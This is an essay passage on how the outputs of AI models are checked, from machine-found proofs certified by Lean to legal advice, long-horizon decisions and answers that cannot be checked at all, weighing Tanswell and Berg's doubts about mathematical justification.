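New theorems are the hardest test of checking because no known answer exists to compare them with. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof on the third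 day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof.

Like the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, these results come from attempts that passed a check. They don't reveal how often a model's unchecked attempts are right. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is a valid proof and that a checker rejects all the others. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one valid proof is

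$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

A lab in this position would almost always succeed, although 99.9 per cent of what its model wrote was wrong.

The checker can only confirm a valid proof if the model produces one, though. If only one attempt in a trillion were valid, no lab could run enough of them, and random typing would succeed far less often than that. A model that finds a long proof within days must be producing valid steps far more often than chance.

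A checker has to be more accurate when valid attempts are rarer. If one attempt in a thousand is valid and the checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, about half of the proofs it accepts will be false. If it wrongly accepts only one false proof in a million, about 99.9 per cent will be valid. A tired referee could easily accept one false proof in a thousand, while Lean should accept far fewer than one in a million.

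### Does checking justify the result?

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that none of this gives mathematicians proper mathematical justification, by which they mean something stricter than good evidence. For example, the Miller-Rabin test can show that a number is overwhelmingly likely to be prime, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof.

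Part of Tanswell and Berg's case is Kripke's problem again. They argue that a model with a perfect record might still treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof. They accept that one could say this about people too, but they think people share a biology, a culture and a long record of agreement, whereas models already behave in strange ways.

People could check the proofs, but Tanswell and Berg think people are bad at this. They use the writer Cory Doctorow's image of a "reverse centaur", in which the machine does the thinking and the human provides the legs. Mathematicians know where other mathematicians tend to make mistakes, but a model can make them anywhere, even in routine passages, and its prose reads like an expert's. As models improve, their mistakes get rarer and readers pay less attention.

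A program like Lean can check proofs without the lapses of a bored or tired human, but it accepts only formal code. If a model translates an ordinary proof into that code, the translation may be wrong. Lean might then approve a proof of a slightly different theorem, or one that relies on an extra assumption. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a verdict of "valid" is at best probable, and that someone has to check the translation. That check is again subject to human fatigue.

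The strongest of these worries is about translation, but it is much smaller when people write the formal statement of the theorem themselves. They then have to read and agree on the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, and Lean can list the axioms the proof relies on. Lean will reject a step that uses 2 + 2 = 5 wherever it appears, whatever strange concepts the model has. Tanswell and Berg quote Talia Ringer making nearly this point about "theorems we have already stated", but their reply is mostly about proofs that a model has translated from prose.

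The reverse-centaur problem varies greatly between results. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable, is extremely quick to verify, according to Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through that proof and understood it. But nobody will read all 17.4 million lines of Lean behind the generalised Riemann hypothesis, so that proof has the same standing as the four colour theorem's computer proof, which philosophers disputed in the 1970s and most mathematicians now accept.

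The objection is about what kind of justification people get, and it gives no reason to think that the checked results are false. Tanswell and Berg allow that someone could be "almost completely certain" of a result without having mathematical justification for it.

### Where checks are slow, costly or missing

Mathematics and programming are unusual in having checks that are fast, easy to run and nearly perfect. Checking can take much more work in other fields. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, because they had to understand the papers first. Even then, they disagreed about whether the source supported the claim in about one case in thirteen.

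Access to ground truth helps only if someone uses it to check the model's output. A lawyer can look up whether a court case exists in a minute or so, yet *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with hallucinations in April 2026. It describes a bigger risk for people without a lawyer, who may include a mistaken legal idea in their question. If the model builds on that idea, its advice can be wrong even when every case it cites is real.

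Some checks come too late to be much help. Patel's example was a startup, whose founders may learn only after ten years whether it worked. Sutton answered that a learner can predict the final result and treat changes in its prediction as feedback. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning rises, and that increase reinforces the move before the game ends. But the estimate also comes from a learned function. A chess program can correct that function using the results of millions of finished games, but few people finish more than a handful of startups, and conditions change in between.

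Developers can also use more text to make up for missing checkers. One project, described by He and colleagues, turned questions and answers from the web, on subjects including law and social science, into multiple-choice problems that a program can mark. This makes it possible to reward models in subjects that have no equivalent of Lean. However, the model is rewarded for matching the web page's answer, so a widely repeated mistake can still count as correct.

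Some answers cannot be checked against anything. If nobody recorded a person's birth date and everyone who knew it has died, no search, reward or proof checker can correct a model that gives a date.
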